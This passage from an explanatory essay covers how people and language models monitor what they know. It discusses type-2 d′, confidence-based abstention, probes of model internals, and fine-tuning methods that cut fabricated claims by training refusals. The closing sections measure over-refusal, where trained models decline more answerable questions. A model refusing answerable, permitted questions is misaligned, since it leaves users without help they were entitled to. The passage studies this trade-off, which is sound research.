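Critics accept that early confidence carries information but think Wixted and Wells make it sound safer than it is. Real police procedures often fall short of the fair conditions, and investigators may not be able to tell afterwards whether they met them. The figures also depend on how often the suspect is guilty. Suppose witnesses confidently identify 30% of guilty suspects and 1% of innocent ones. If half of all suspects are guilty, about 97% of the confident identifications are correct. If the police put people in line-ups on thin evidence and only 10% are guilty, the figure drops to 77%, even though the witnesses perform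 just as well. This objection seems to me the more serious one because a court rarely knows which situation it is in.

### Separating insight from a readiness to say yes

To compare how well people monitor their own memory, psychologists need a measure that doesn't rise just because someone says "I know" often. They use type-2 d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory, originally a way to measure how well people detect faint signals. "Type 2" means that people are judging their own answers rather than something in the world.

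$$d'_{\text{type 2}} = z\big(P(\text{“I know”} \mid \text{right})\big) - z\big(P(\text{“I know”} \mid \text{wrong})\big)$$

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

| | "I know" when right | "I know" when wrong | Type-2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
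| Anna | 84% | 50% | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Ben | 50% | 16% | 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| Clara | 84% | 84% | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Anna says "I know" much more readily than Ben, but both are equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Clara says it as often as Anna when she is right, but she says it just as often when she is wrong, so her "I know" doesn't indicate whether her answer is right.

Counting how often each person's self-judgement is correct would be simpler but misleading. On an easy test, where each person gets 80% of the answers right, Anna judges herself correctly 77% of the time, Clara 70% and Ben 57%. Clara has no insight, but she beats Ben because she says "I know" more often, which is usually true on an easy test. On a hard test, where they each get 20% right, Ben scores 77% and Anna 57%, even though each person's type-2 d′ is the same on both tests.

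Real data show the same separation. Half of the problems that Schunn and colleagues used were multiplications, and half used an operation they had invented. People chose retrieval more often for the invented operation (39% of the time, compared with 34%), and they also chose it wrongly more often (28%, compared with 20%). But their insight into what they had memorised was about equally good for both, with a type-2 d′ of 2.07 for the invented operation and 1.95 for multiplication. The difference was mostly in how willing they were to choose retrieval.

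The measure assumes that a person's inner evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, which is only roughly true. It also tends to rise with skill at the task, because someone with clear memories can more easily notice an unclear one. Psychologists can correct for this effect of skill in tasks with two possible answers. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. This method estimates the sensitivity to the task reflected in a person's confidence ratings (called meta-d′) and divides it by the sensitivity shown in their answers. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings are as informative as expected from the answers, and a ratio of 0.5 means that they reflect only half the sensitivity that the answers show.

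### What people gain by withholding answers

School tests often make people answer every question, but in conversation or in court, people can decline. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, studied how people use this option. In their experiments, people answered general-knowledge questions twice. The first time, they had to answer every question and rate their confidence. The second time, they could skip questions, and they won money for right answers and lost money for wrong ones.

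People who could withhold answers gave substantially more accurate reports than people who had to answer, but they usually gave fewer right answers in total. They seemed to give an answer only when their confidence was above some cut-off, and their confidence predicted almost perfectly which answers they would give. They raised the cut-off when the penalty for a wrong answer was larger.

The best cut-off follows from the stakes. If a right answer earns G and a wrong one costs L, then answering is better than staying silent when

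$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, a person should answer when they are more than 50% sure. If an error loses ten times what a right answer earns, they should be more than 91% sure. *No Special K!* (2007) applied type-2 signal detection to the same decision on questions from the SAT, the American university entrance test, under lighter and heavier penalties. The lighter penalty was a quarter of a point, which puts the cut-off at 20%. A blind guess among five options has a 20% chance of being right, so anyone who can rule out even one option should answer.

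Payoffs change how many answers people give, but they can't improve people's judgement of which answers are right. Koriat and Goldsmith concluded that the gain in accuracy and the loss in quantity both depend on how well people monitor themselves. When they used deceptive questions, for which people's confidence was a poor guide, the freedom to withhold answers helped much less. The following calculation shows why. Three imaginary people each have an answer in mind for 100 questions, and each has 50 right. They differ only in type-2 d′, which measures how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Under a mild penalty for wrong answers, all three give 84% of their right answers, and under a heavy one they give 50%.

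| Type-2 d′ | Mild penalty: right / wrong answers given | Accuracy | Heavy penalty: right / wrong answers given | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 / 42 | 50% | 25 / 25 | 50% |
| 1 | 42 / 25 | 63% | 25 / 8 | 76% |
| 2 | 42 / 8 | 84% | 25 / 1 | 96% |

All three people withhold the same number of right answers, 8 under the mild penalty and 25 under the heavy one. The person with the best insight also withholds almost every wrong answer, but half of what the person with no insight says is wrong, however little they say. A stricter penalty is therefore a poor way to improve the accuracy of someone who can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

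People who are unsure can also give a less precise answer instead of staying silent. For example, someone who doubts that an event happened in 1931 can say that it happened in the early 1930s. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) call this control over the "grain size" of an answer, and their early results suggested that people use it strategically, weighing the value of being precise against the risk of being wrong. For a question such as a birth year, a coarser answer often seems better than "I don't know" because it can still convey part of what the person remembers.

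### What feedback can teach

People are often overconfident. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested whether feedback helps. In each of the first experiment's eleven sessions, participants estimated the probability that each of 200 answers was correct, then received detailed feedback on how their confidence compared with their results. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

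Such fast learning suggests that participants mainly relabelled their confidence, for example by saying 75% where they used to say 90%. They could do this without getting better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Relabelling would also explain the poor transfer, because a correction that suits one set of questions may be wrong for an easier or harder set.

Discrimination is harder to improve, and the evidence that training can improve it is mixed. Steyvers and Peters conclude that training can improve both calibration and discrimination, citing an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues (2019). Two groups judged images over eight sessions. One received feedback on their confidence, and the other only on whether their judgements were right. The first group's confidence became better calibrated, and the improvement extended to a memory task they hadn't trained on. Part of the improvement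 came from better discrimination, after allowing for skill at the task.

But Rouy and colleagues (2022) pointed out two flaws in this experiment. Participants earned no reward in the first session, which served as the baseline, and the instructions for the confidence scale didn't match how rewards worked. When they ran a similar experiment without these flaws, they found moderate evidence that the training had no effect. There is solid evidence that training improves calibration. It may also improve discrimination, but that isn't well established.

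We might expect this difference, because feedback can improve discrimination only if the person has a useful clue they have been ignoring or underrating. If right answers come to mind faster than wrong ones, as Koriat supposed, then someone who had been judging by how much they remembered could learn to consider speed as well. Someone who already uses every clue they have can learn only how confident to be. People may also be limited by something other than feedback. Steyvers and Peters note that apparent overconfidence can be the best policy under some rewards. For example, a contestant who loses nothing by a wrong guess has no reason to sound unsure. They also note that the way an experimenter presents feedback can change the strategy a person adopts.

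### What a learner would need

To say "I know" at the right times, a learner needs some clue that differs between its right and wrong answers. The clue can be indirect, such as familiarity or ease of recall, which both work well for people on most questions but can mislead. It also helps people greatly that often no answer comes to mind. A language model may lack this advantage because it can continue any text.

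A learner also needs to find out whether its own answers were right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants improved because the feedback compared their confidence with their own results. They could not have learned how often they were wrong when they were 90% confident by reading someone else's correct answers, even with that person's confidence stated for each one. Finally, to use what it has learned about itself, the learner must be free to withhold an answer or give a vaguer one, and it must be penalized for wrong guesses.

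Reinforcement learning can give a model both feedback and the option to withhold an answer. But if the model has no useful clue to whether its answer is correct, rewarding abstention would only make it answer fewer questions, with the same error rate on those it does answer.

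## Whether a model carries a usable signal of what it knows

Language models carry clues to whether their answers are right. Researchers have found them in a model's judgments of its own answers, in how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly, and in its internal activity. It is less clear how much of this signal reflects what the particular model knows and how much reflects which questions are hard for any model.

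### Asking a model about its own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its own answer labeled as a "proposed answer" and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)".

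With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Twenty examples made it reasonably well calibrated, but adding examples helped less with telling right answers from wrong ones. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than from larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model's mistakes are more plausible.

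P(True) comes from token probabilities. Steyvers and Peters report that such measures generally separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence models state in words. A model can therefore have a better signal of what it knows than its stated confidence suggests.

Kadavath's group also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right, called P(IK) for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the fraction that were right as the target, so 20 right answers gave a target of two-thirds. They added a small component that outputs a probability instead of a word, and fine-tuned the whole model with it. The table shows the AUROC of the largest model's predictions after training on trivia alone and after training on four kinds of task.

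| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python code | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Some of what the model learned from trivia carried over to other tasks, but its calibration often didn't. On story completion, the trivia-trained model gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always assigning 50%.

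The predictions changed with the information available. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. When a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, the prediction rose to 78%, even though the predictor had been trained only on questions without accompanying text. The predictor had therefore learned more than which questions sound obscure.

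However, a high chance of answering correctly doesn't always mean the model knows the answer. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, gave the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. The model would be right about three-quarters of the time by picking numbers at random, and P(IK) would be high.

Kadavath and colleagues also studied models trained with RL on human preferences. The models' probabilities for multiple-choice answers were badly calibrated, but flattening them all by the same amount largely corrected this on three tests. RL seems to have exaggerated the signal in these models without destroying it.

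### Agreement between answers and internal activity

Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by the agreement among sampled answers, which requires neither extra training nor access to a model's internals. Samples can also improve P(True). Kadavath's group showed a model several sampled answers to a question, such as Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington for the third US president, before asking whether a particular one was true. This clearly improved the model's judgement on tasks with short answers, but it helped less with long ones.

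Agreement is misleading when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. A classifier that uses the model's internal activity can sometimes do better. Each layer of the model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers. A linear classifier, or "probe", multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right. It learns the weights from answers already marked as right or wrong.

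In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared such a classifier with other signals. Among other questions, they asked Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
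| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

The model would answer "BMW" about three-quarters of the time, so agreement between samples would suggest fairly high confidence in a wrong answer. P(True) is low for some of the wrong answers, but it is the same for "BMW Group", which is wrong, as for "Volvo Buses", which is right. Only the classifier ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. But it gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below 50%, so a developer would need to recalibrate its scores before using them to decide when the model should abstain.

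### Familiar names and unknown facts

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues split a model's activity into "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a sport or a first name. They found some features for names the model knows and others for names it doesn't. Changing these features affected whether the model treated a question as one it could answer.

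Later work traced the process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Without the formatting that marks a conversation with a user, the model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replies that it can't find a record of him. In a conversation, features that promote "I can't answer" seem to be active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the other two groups, and the model answers "basketball".

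Experiments that changed the features directly mostly support this account. When researchers boosted the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes expressed uncertainty. But boosting the unfamiliar-name features didn't make it decline the question about Jordan, and the other changes had interesting effects only when they were large. These features are probably only part of the mechanism.

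The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the known-answer features, and suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

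People made a similar mistake in Reder and Ritter's arithmetic experiments, where familiar numbers made them feel they knew the answer to a new problem. If models rely heavily on familiarity, they should fabricate more about minor details of famous people than about unknown people. A test that uses only invented names would then make a model look more honest than it is.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

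A model could predict its own success better than chance just by recognising obscure topics. To address this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of roughly equal ability that had trained on different text. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than each other's.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes testing whether a model has privileged access to its own state by checking whether it reports that state more accurately than another model with the same outside information.

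In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU exam questions. They trained both models to predict whether Llama would get a question right. When the models weren't shown Llama's answers, Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2%. This is only weak evidence against a large advantage for self-prediction, because Llama scores 78.3% on MMLU, so always predicting "right" would have been about as accurate as either model.

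When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. It judged Llama3.1-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 when trained on that model's record alone and 0.807 for Llama3.1-8B's own P(True). Another model can therefore judge a model's answers better than the model itself can. But a judge that sees the answer can check it against its own knowledge, so this comparison partly measures which model knows more.

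In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argued that ordinary question sets can hide self-knowledge. They tested three models with 7–9 billion parameters and found that any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Someone who knew only whether one model had answered correctly could therefore predict whether another had with about 80% accuracy.

The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers read that model's activity at the end of the question, and others read a different model's activity on the same question. Over full test sets, a model's own activity gave little or no advantage. The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activity was the better predictor in all nine combinations of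 model and question set. In maths it had no advantage, and on one set of school-level problems the other models' activity was often the better predictor.

This contrast is plausible because the difficulty of a maths problem depends largely on the problem itself, while the facts a model can recall depend more on its training. The factual advantage also grew in the later layers, as we would expect if it came from retrieving a memory.

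But the advantage was small. In a version of the analysis that added a 32-billion-parameter model as a competitor, Gemma's own activity beat the best alternative on TriviaQA by 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers. Judging from the reported figures, its average AUROC was only about 0.53, barely better than guessing, and about 0.56 at the best layer. These are hard cases, since models tend to disagree on questions near the limits of their knowledge.

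The comparison also puts the other model at a disadvantage. On these questions, it is right exactly when the first model is wrong, so any sign of its own success indicates that the first model was wrong. This could account for part of the gap, but even then a model's activity would contain some information about its own success beyond the general difficulty of the question.

Ashuach and colleagues discuss two less encouraging results from 2025. Seo and colleagues traced much of the accuracy of such classifiers to superficial patterns in the questions. Chi and colleagues found that when a model fabricates because it has retrieved a wrong association, its internal state looks the same as when it answers correctly. The Volvo example suggests that classifiers can catch some of these errors, which would be impossible if the internal states always looked the same.

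Test results also conflict on whether models can predict their own behaviour, as opposed to their accuracy. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models were given a measured history of their own behaviour and predicted how they would behave. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 for an outside model given the same history. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models that had given the same answers. This held for every model family tested, including one that doesn't produce a separate reasoning trace. Models may use information when explaining an answer that they don't use when forecasting their behaviour.

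For factual questions, a model most likely carries a strong signal of how hard a question is for models in general and a weak signal of whether it can answer the question itself. The general signal is enough to remove many errors, because models tend to fail on the same questions. But a model that relied on it alone would decline obscure questions it could answer, and would fabricate answers when it lacked a fact that most models have.

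### How models compare with people

In 2024, Cash and colleagues gave people and language models the same tasks and asked them how confident they were. According to Steyvers and Peters, both tended to be overconfident, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Liu and colleagues add that some commercial models have done better than people on particular tasks, such as predicting the results of American football games, but caution that these experiments often used fewer than 50 examples.

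People and models differed most clearly when they judged their performance after a task. People could adjust their confidence to reflect how they had done, but the models had trouble doing so. One possible reason, though only a guess, is that a person can remember struggling with a question, while a model may have only the text of its answers, which can sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong. Kadavath and colleagues also note that language models typically have no explicit way to tell their own words from words someone else supplied.

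Other studies that Liu and colleagues review found similar weaknesses. Barkan and colleagues reported that leading models predicted their success at tasks better than chance, but their predictions didn't improve as they became more familiar with the task. Huff and Ulakçı found that GPT models largely failed to predict their own later memory performance, a prediction psychologists often ask people to make as they study.

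Some of these limits may not last. Cash and Oppenheimer found that GPT-5 was about as good as people at reporting how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision, while the earlier GPT-4o was not. Reporting those weights is a different skill from judging whether an answer is right, but the finding is a reason not to assume that results from 2024 apply to current models.

### Facts a model holds but does not state

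The Volvo example also shows that a model can have information about the right answer and still give a wrong one. *Inside-Out* calls this "hidden knowledge" and measures it by comparing pairs of right and wrong answers, much as AUROC does, but within a single question. The two right and four wrong answers about the B58 make eight pairs. The probability of generating each answer ranks the right answer higher in three of these pairs, P(True) in five, and the classifier in all eight.

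Gekhman and colleagues did this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three small models and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. The classifier ranked more pairs correctly than any score based on token probabilities, for every model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. So hidden knowledge varies a lot between models, and a method that recovers it in one may recover little in another.

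For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases may be luck, especially where the samples contained few different wrong answers. The classifier is unlikely to have learned the facts from its training, because the researchers trained it on only about 2,000 questions and kept the test facts out of them.

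Using this knowledge is harder than detecting it. When the researchers chose the sampled answer with the highest classifier score, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they also added the correct answer to the candidates, accuracy reached 32.0%. Much of the potential gain was lost because the model didn't generate the answer the classifier would have picked.

Calderon and colleagues found the same kind of gap in much larger models, without looking inside them. They compared rare facts, from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored most of the rare facts but had more trouble recalling them. When shown the original passage up to the missing words, it could supply 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it could supply, it passed the four-question test on only 63.3% of the rare ones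 and 84.6% of the popular ones when answering without reasoning.

Reasoning before answering let models designed to reason recover 40–65% of the facts that they could supply in context but not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts that they couldn't supply even in context. Calderon and colleagues liken this to finding a name on the tip of one's tongue after some effort. They also found a parallel with the feeling of knowing. When a question reversed the original order of a fact, most models did worse if they had to produce the answer, but not if they could choose it from a list.

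A model can also recall a fact and fail to use it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. In one example, the description says that a physicist did not formulate special relativity, and the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may still choose Einstein because it associates him strongly with relativity. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of leading models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Models still made many errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

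These results make it harder to label facts as known or unknown before training. If a developer labels a fact as unknown because the model never produces it, and then trains the model to answer "I don't know", the model may learn to withhold a fact it has stored. That answer can still be right for a user, since the model would otherwise have given a wrong one, unless another prompt or some reasoning would have brought out the fact. Developers should therefore base the labels on tests run under the conditions in which people will use the model. In Calderon's experiments, leading models could reliably recall 10–20% of the facts only after reasoning, so the correct label for those facts depends on whether reasoning is switched on.

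## Rewriting demonstrations to fit what the model knows

If SFT teaches guessing because the writers know more than the model, a developer can keep SFT and change the demonstrations. The general procedure is to split each training answer into claims, test which ones the base model knows, and delete or replace the rest. The simplest versions treat a whole answer as one claim. An early example was Kang's matched model, which was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions. It worked because a model answers unfamiliar questions with whatever response it was trained to give to such questions.

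### Marking or replacing whole answers

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, asked a base model every training question once and sorted the questions by whether it answered correctly. Their default method kept the correct answer in both groups, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. The model therefore still trains on facts it lacks, which can damage its existing knowledge unless the developer also uses a method such as self-distillation. A variant replaces the answers in the second group with an expression of uncertainty. Later papers also use this variant, and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies it to models that look up documents before answering. Cheng and colleagues (2024) built a similar "I don't know" dataset for chat models, labelling each question from several sampled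 answers.

Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are right. R-Tuning beat ordinary SFT in ten of twelve comparisons, though six of the ten gains were under one point. The largest gain was on MMLU exam questions, where the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 68.9% with R-Tuning and 51.9% with ordinary SFT. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so these gains alone don't show better self-knowledge.

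The trained models also refused 87–99% of questions that had false premises or asked about invented things, compared with 1–35% after ordinary SFT. That test contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

Another variant needs no reference answers. It samples ten answers to each question and marks the half of the questions with the most varied answers as "unsure". The cut-off is always half, however much the model knows. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will also learn to label that answer "sure".

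The labels may also reflect how hard a question is in general more than what a particular model knows. Zhang and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5, and on three of the five datasets its answers varied more for questions the smaller models had got wrong. A model trained on such labels could learn to hedge on hard questions without using any signal of what it knows.

Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models describes a knowledge-probing step that starts from the pretraining text. The model generated a question from a passage and answered it several times, and Meta used the model again to judge the answers against the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, the model generated a refusal as the training target. The method doesn't depend on human demonstrations, and it tests the model on facts it has encountered. The model may therefore have stored some of the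 facts labeled as unknown but be unable to recall them.

### Editing an answer claim by claim

A biography or an explanation usually mixes facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, so a single label for the whole answer wastes the known facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of changing longer answers. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight base model, on 3,468 English prompts from Open Assistant, a crowd-written collection of conversations.

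FLAME (Lin et al., 2024) uses the base model's own answer as the target whenever a prompt calls for factual knowledge. This seems to remove the mismatch between what the writer knows and what the model knows, but base models make things up too, and FLAME trains on those claims as well. It also discards facts in the human answer that the base model knows but didn't mention.

UNIT, a method from 2025, keeps the human answer except for claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. This probability takes little compute to calculate, but it depends on how a claim is worded and where it appears in the answer.

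Becker and colleagues added two methods of their own. Evidence Rewrite is a repair of FLAME. The base model writes an answer and expands it, a second model checks each claim against Wikipedia, and only the supported claims go into the training answer. Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and tests the base model's memory directly:

1. GPT-5-mini, acting as a helper, splits the answer into claims. It includes knowledge that the answer relies on without stating, such as the number of lines in a haiku. Opinions and other claims that need no stored knowledge always stay.
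2. For each remaining claim, the helper writes five questions that make sense on their own.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. The helper labels each of the ten answers as stating the claim, contradicting it or doing neither.
5. A claim counts as known if at least two questions drew an answer that states it and no more than two drew an answer that contradicts it.
6. The helper removes the unknown claims with the smallest possible edits. If too little remains, it replaces the whole answer with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

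Written as a formula, with $e_j$ and $d_j$ for the number of answers to question $j$ that state and contradict the claim, the rule is

$$\text{known} \iff \#\{j : e_j \ge 1\} \ge 2 \;\text{ and }\; \#\{j : d_j \ge 1\} \le 2$$

The first condition protects against questions that reveal the answer. The second allows for vague questions, which can get a correct answer that conflicts with the claim.

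One prompt in the data is "what is dark matter". The human answer defines it as a hypothetical form of matter that doesn't interact with the electromagnetic field, and adds that it makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model was asked about that share in five ways, and all ten of its answers were 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. These answers contradicted the claim, so it counted as unknown and the helper deleted it. At least eight of ten answers supported each of the other seven claims that needed stored knowledge, so the helper left the definition as it was. The deleted claim is true, but the deletion was intended because the test is whether this model would have produced that claim.

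In another case, the human answer correctly identified some lyrics as being from the Beatles song "Dear Prudence". The base model attributed them to U2's "Beautiful Day" ten times out of ten, so Recall Rewrite replaced the human answer with a refusal. A method that relied on agreement between samples would have labelled the U2 attribution as knowledge. Recall Rewrite caught the error because it could compare the samples with the human answer. The fine-tuned model won't have that answer, though, and the consistency of its own samples gives no sign that "Beautiful Day" is wrong.

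Most answers changed only slightly. The base model knew 79% of the 39,853 claims that needed stored knowledge, and the typical rewritten answer kept 97% of its characters. Refusals replaced 302 answers, or about 9%.

### Fewer errors and fewer biographies

Becker and colleagues asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages, and an automated checker compared every claim with the person's page. The numbers of unsupported claims below are calculated from the other columns.

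| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers, unchanged | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

FLAME did not help in this set-up, and it did no better on WildHalu, a second test with 500 people, places and things, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. Using demonstrations from a writer who knows exactly what the model knows is evidently not enough if that writer guesses.

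Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the false claims, but also about half of the true ones. UNIT removed about a third of the false claims and almost none of the true ones. Some developers would prefer UNIT's result.

Becker and colleagues also report FActScore, the average share of supported claims per biography. They count each refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused every request would score 100. Recall Rewrite scores 76.4, compared with 34.1 for ordinary SFT, but 50.4 of its points come from 252 refusals. In the 248 biographies it did write, an average of about 52% of claims are supported. Becker and colleagues warn that the higher score reflects a more conservative model rather than better writing at equal coverage.

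The share of supported claims leaves out refusals, so it can rise either because a model writes more accurate biographies or because it declines the hardest cases. To separate these effects, we can compare the models on the 248 people both wrote about. For these people, ordinary SFT averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, while Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The share of true claims rose from about 49% to 56%. Of the 20-point improvement in the table, roughly 12 points came from declining to write about certain people and 8 from more accurate biographies of the rest.

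Declining was usually the right choice. The Recall Rewrite model declined to describe 252 people. The ordinary model described 248 of them, and for 224 fewer than 40% of its claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer, with one true claim and 21 false ones. Only one of the refusals was for someone the ordinary model had got mostly right, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The refusals were less accurate on WildHalu, where eight of the 55 were for subjects the ordinary model knew well. One was the drug Lovenox, for which all 21 of the ordinary model's claims were true.

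### Changing only which claims are known

The methods in these comparisons differ in both how much they delete and how many refusals they create, so Becker and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained Qwen 3 4B on the same prompts in three separate runs, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The ordinary answers contained only known claims in one run, equal numbers of known and unknown claims in another, and only unknown claims in the third. All three runs kept the claims that needed no stored knowledge.

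| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals, biographies | Share supported, biographies | Refusals, WildHalu | Share supported, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

This is close to a direct test of the imitation argument, which predicts that a model will fabricate more if unknown facts replace known ones in its demonstrations. Unlike the models in Gekhman's main experiment, all three models here had seen refusals and could learn to refuse. Two of them almost never refused when writing biographies, apparently because their other training answers stated facts the models didn't know. Damaged memory doesn't easily explain this result, since a model that has lost facts should refuse more often.

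Training on an even mix of known and unknown claims did almost as badly as training on unknown claims alone. This may be because the researchers balanced the claims within each answer, so hardly any answer contained only claims the model knew. If so, removing some unknown claims from every answer may help much less than removing all of them from some answers.

The test used only one small model and one dataset, and the training answers differed in length. They averaged 16.5 claims with known claims only, 13.8 with the mixture and 12.6 with unknown claims only, because unknown claims were scarcer. Slightly shorter answers seem unlikely to explain the drop in refusals from 214 to 13, but the test doesn't rule this out.

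A more serious problem is that claims unknown to Qwen are probably obscure to most models, so the test doesn't show whether the training answers must fit Qwen's knowledge or only avoid obscure facts. Becker and colleagues also rewrote answers for OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Training each model on the answers rewritten for the other would help separate the two explanations.

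Training on known claims alone doesn't make the model cautious either. Another experiment used the standard Recall Rewrite filter but kept only 100 refusals in the training data instead of 302. Refusals on biographies fell from 252 to 66, and the share of supported claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's 45.1%. The model also made only 2,989 supported claims, compared with UNIT's 5,043. Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage therefore depends on having enough refusals in the training data, although the controlled test shows that refusals have little effect when the other answers go beyond what the model knows.

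### False refusals

UnknownBench, a set of three tests, helps check how well models target their refusals, because half of its questions are answerable and the rest have false premises or mention invented things. Becker and colleagues report the share of refusals that were correct and the share of unanswerable questions refused. From these we can calculate how many answerable questions each model refused. The last column uses d′, which is also used to score people's self-judgements, to measure how well refusals separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Each cell gives ordinary SFT first and Recall Rewrite second.

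| Test | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premises (FalseQA) | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% | 1.37 → 1.12 |
| Invented concepts (NEC) | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% | 1.04 → 1.05 |
| Ordinary questions with an invented noun (RefuNQ) | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% | 0.72 → 0.88 |

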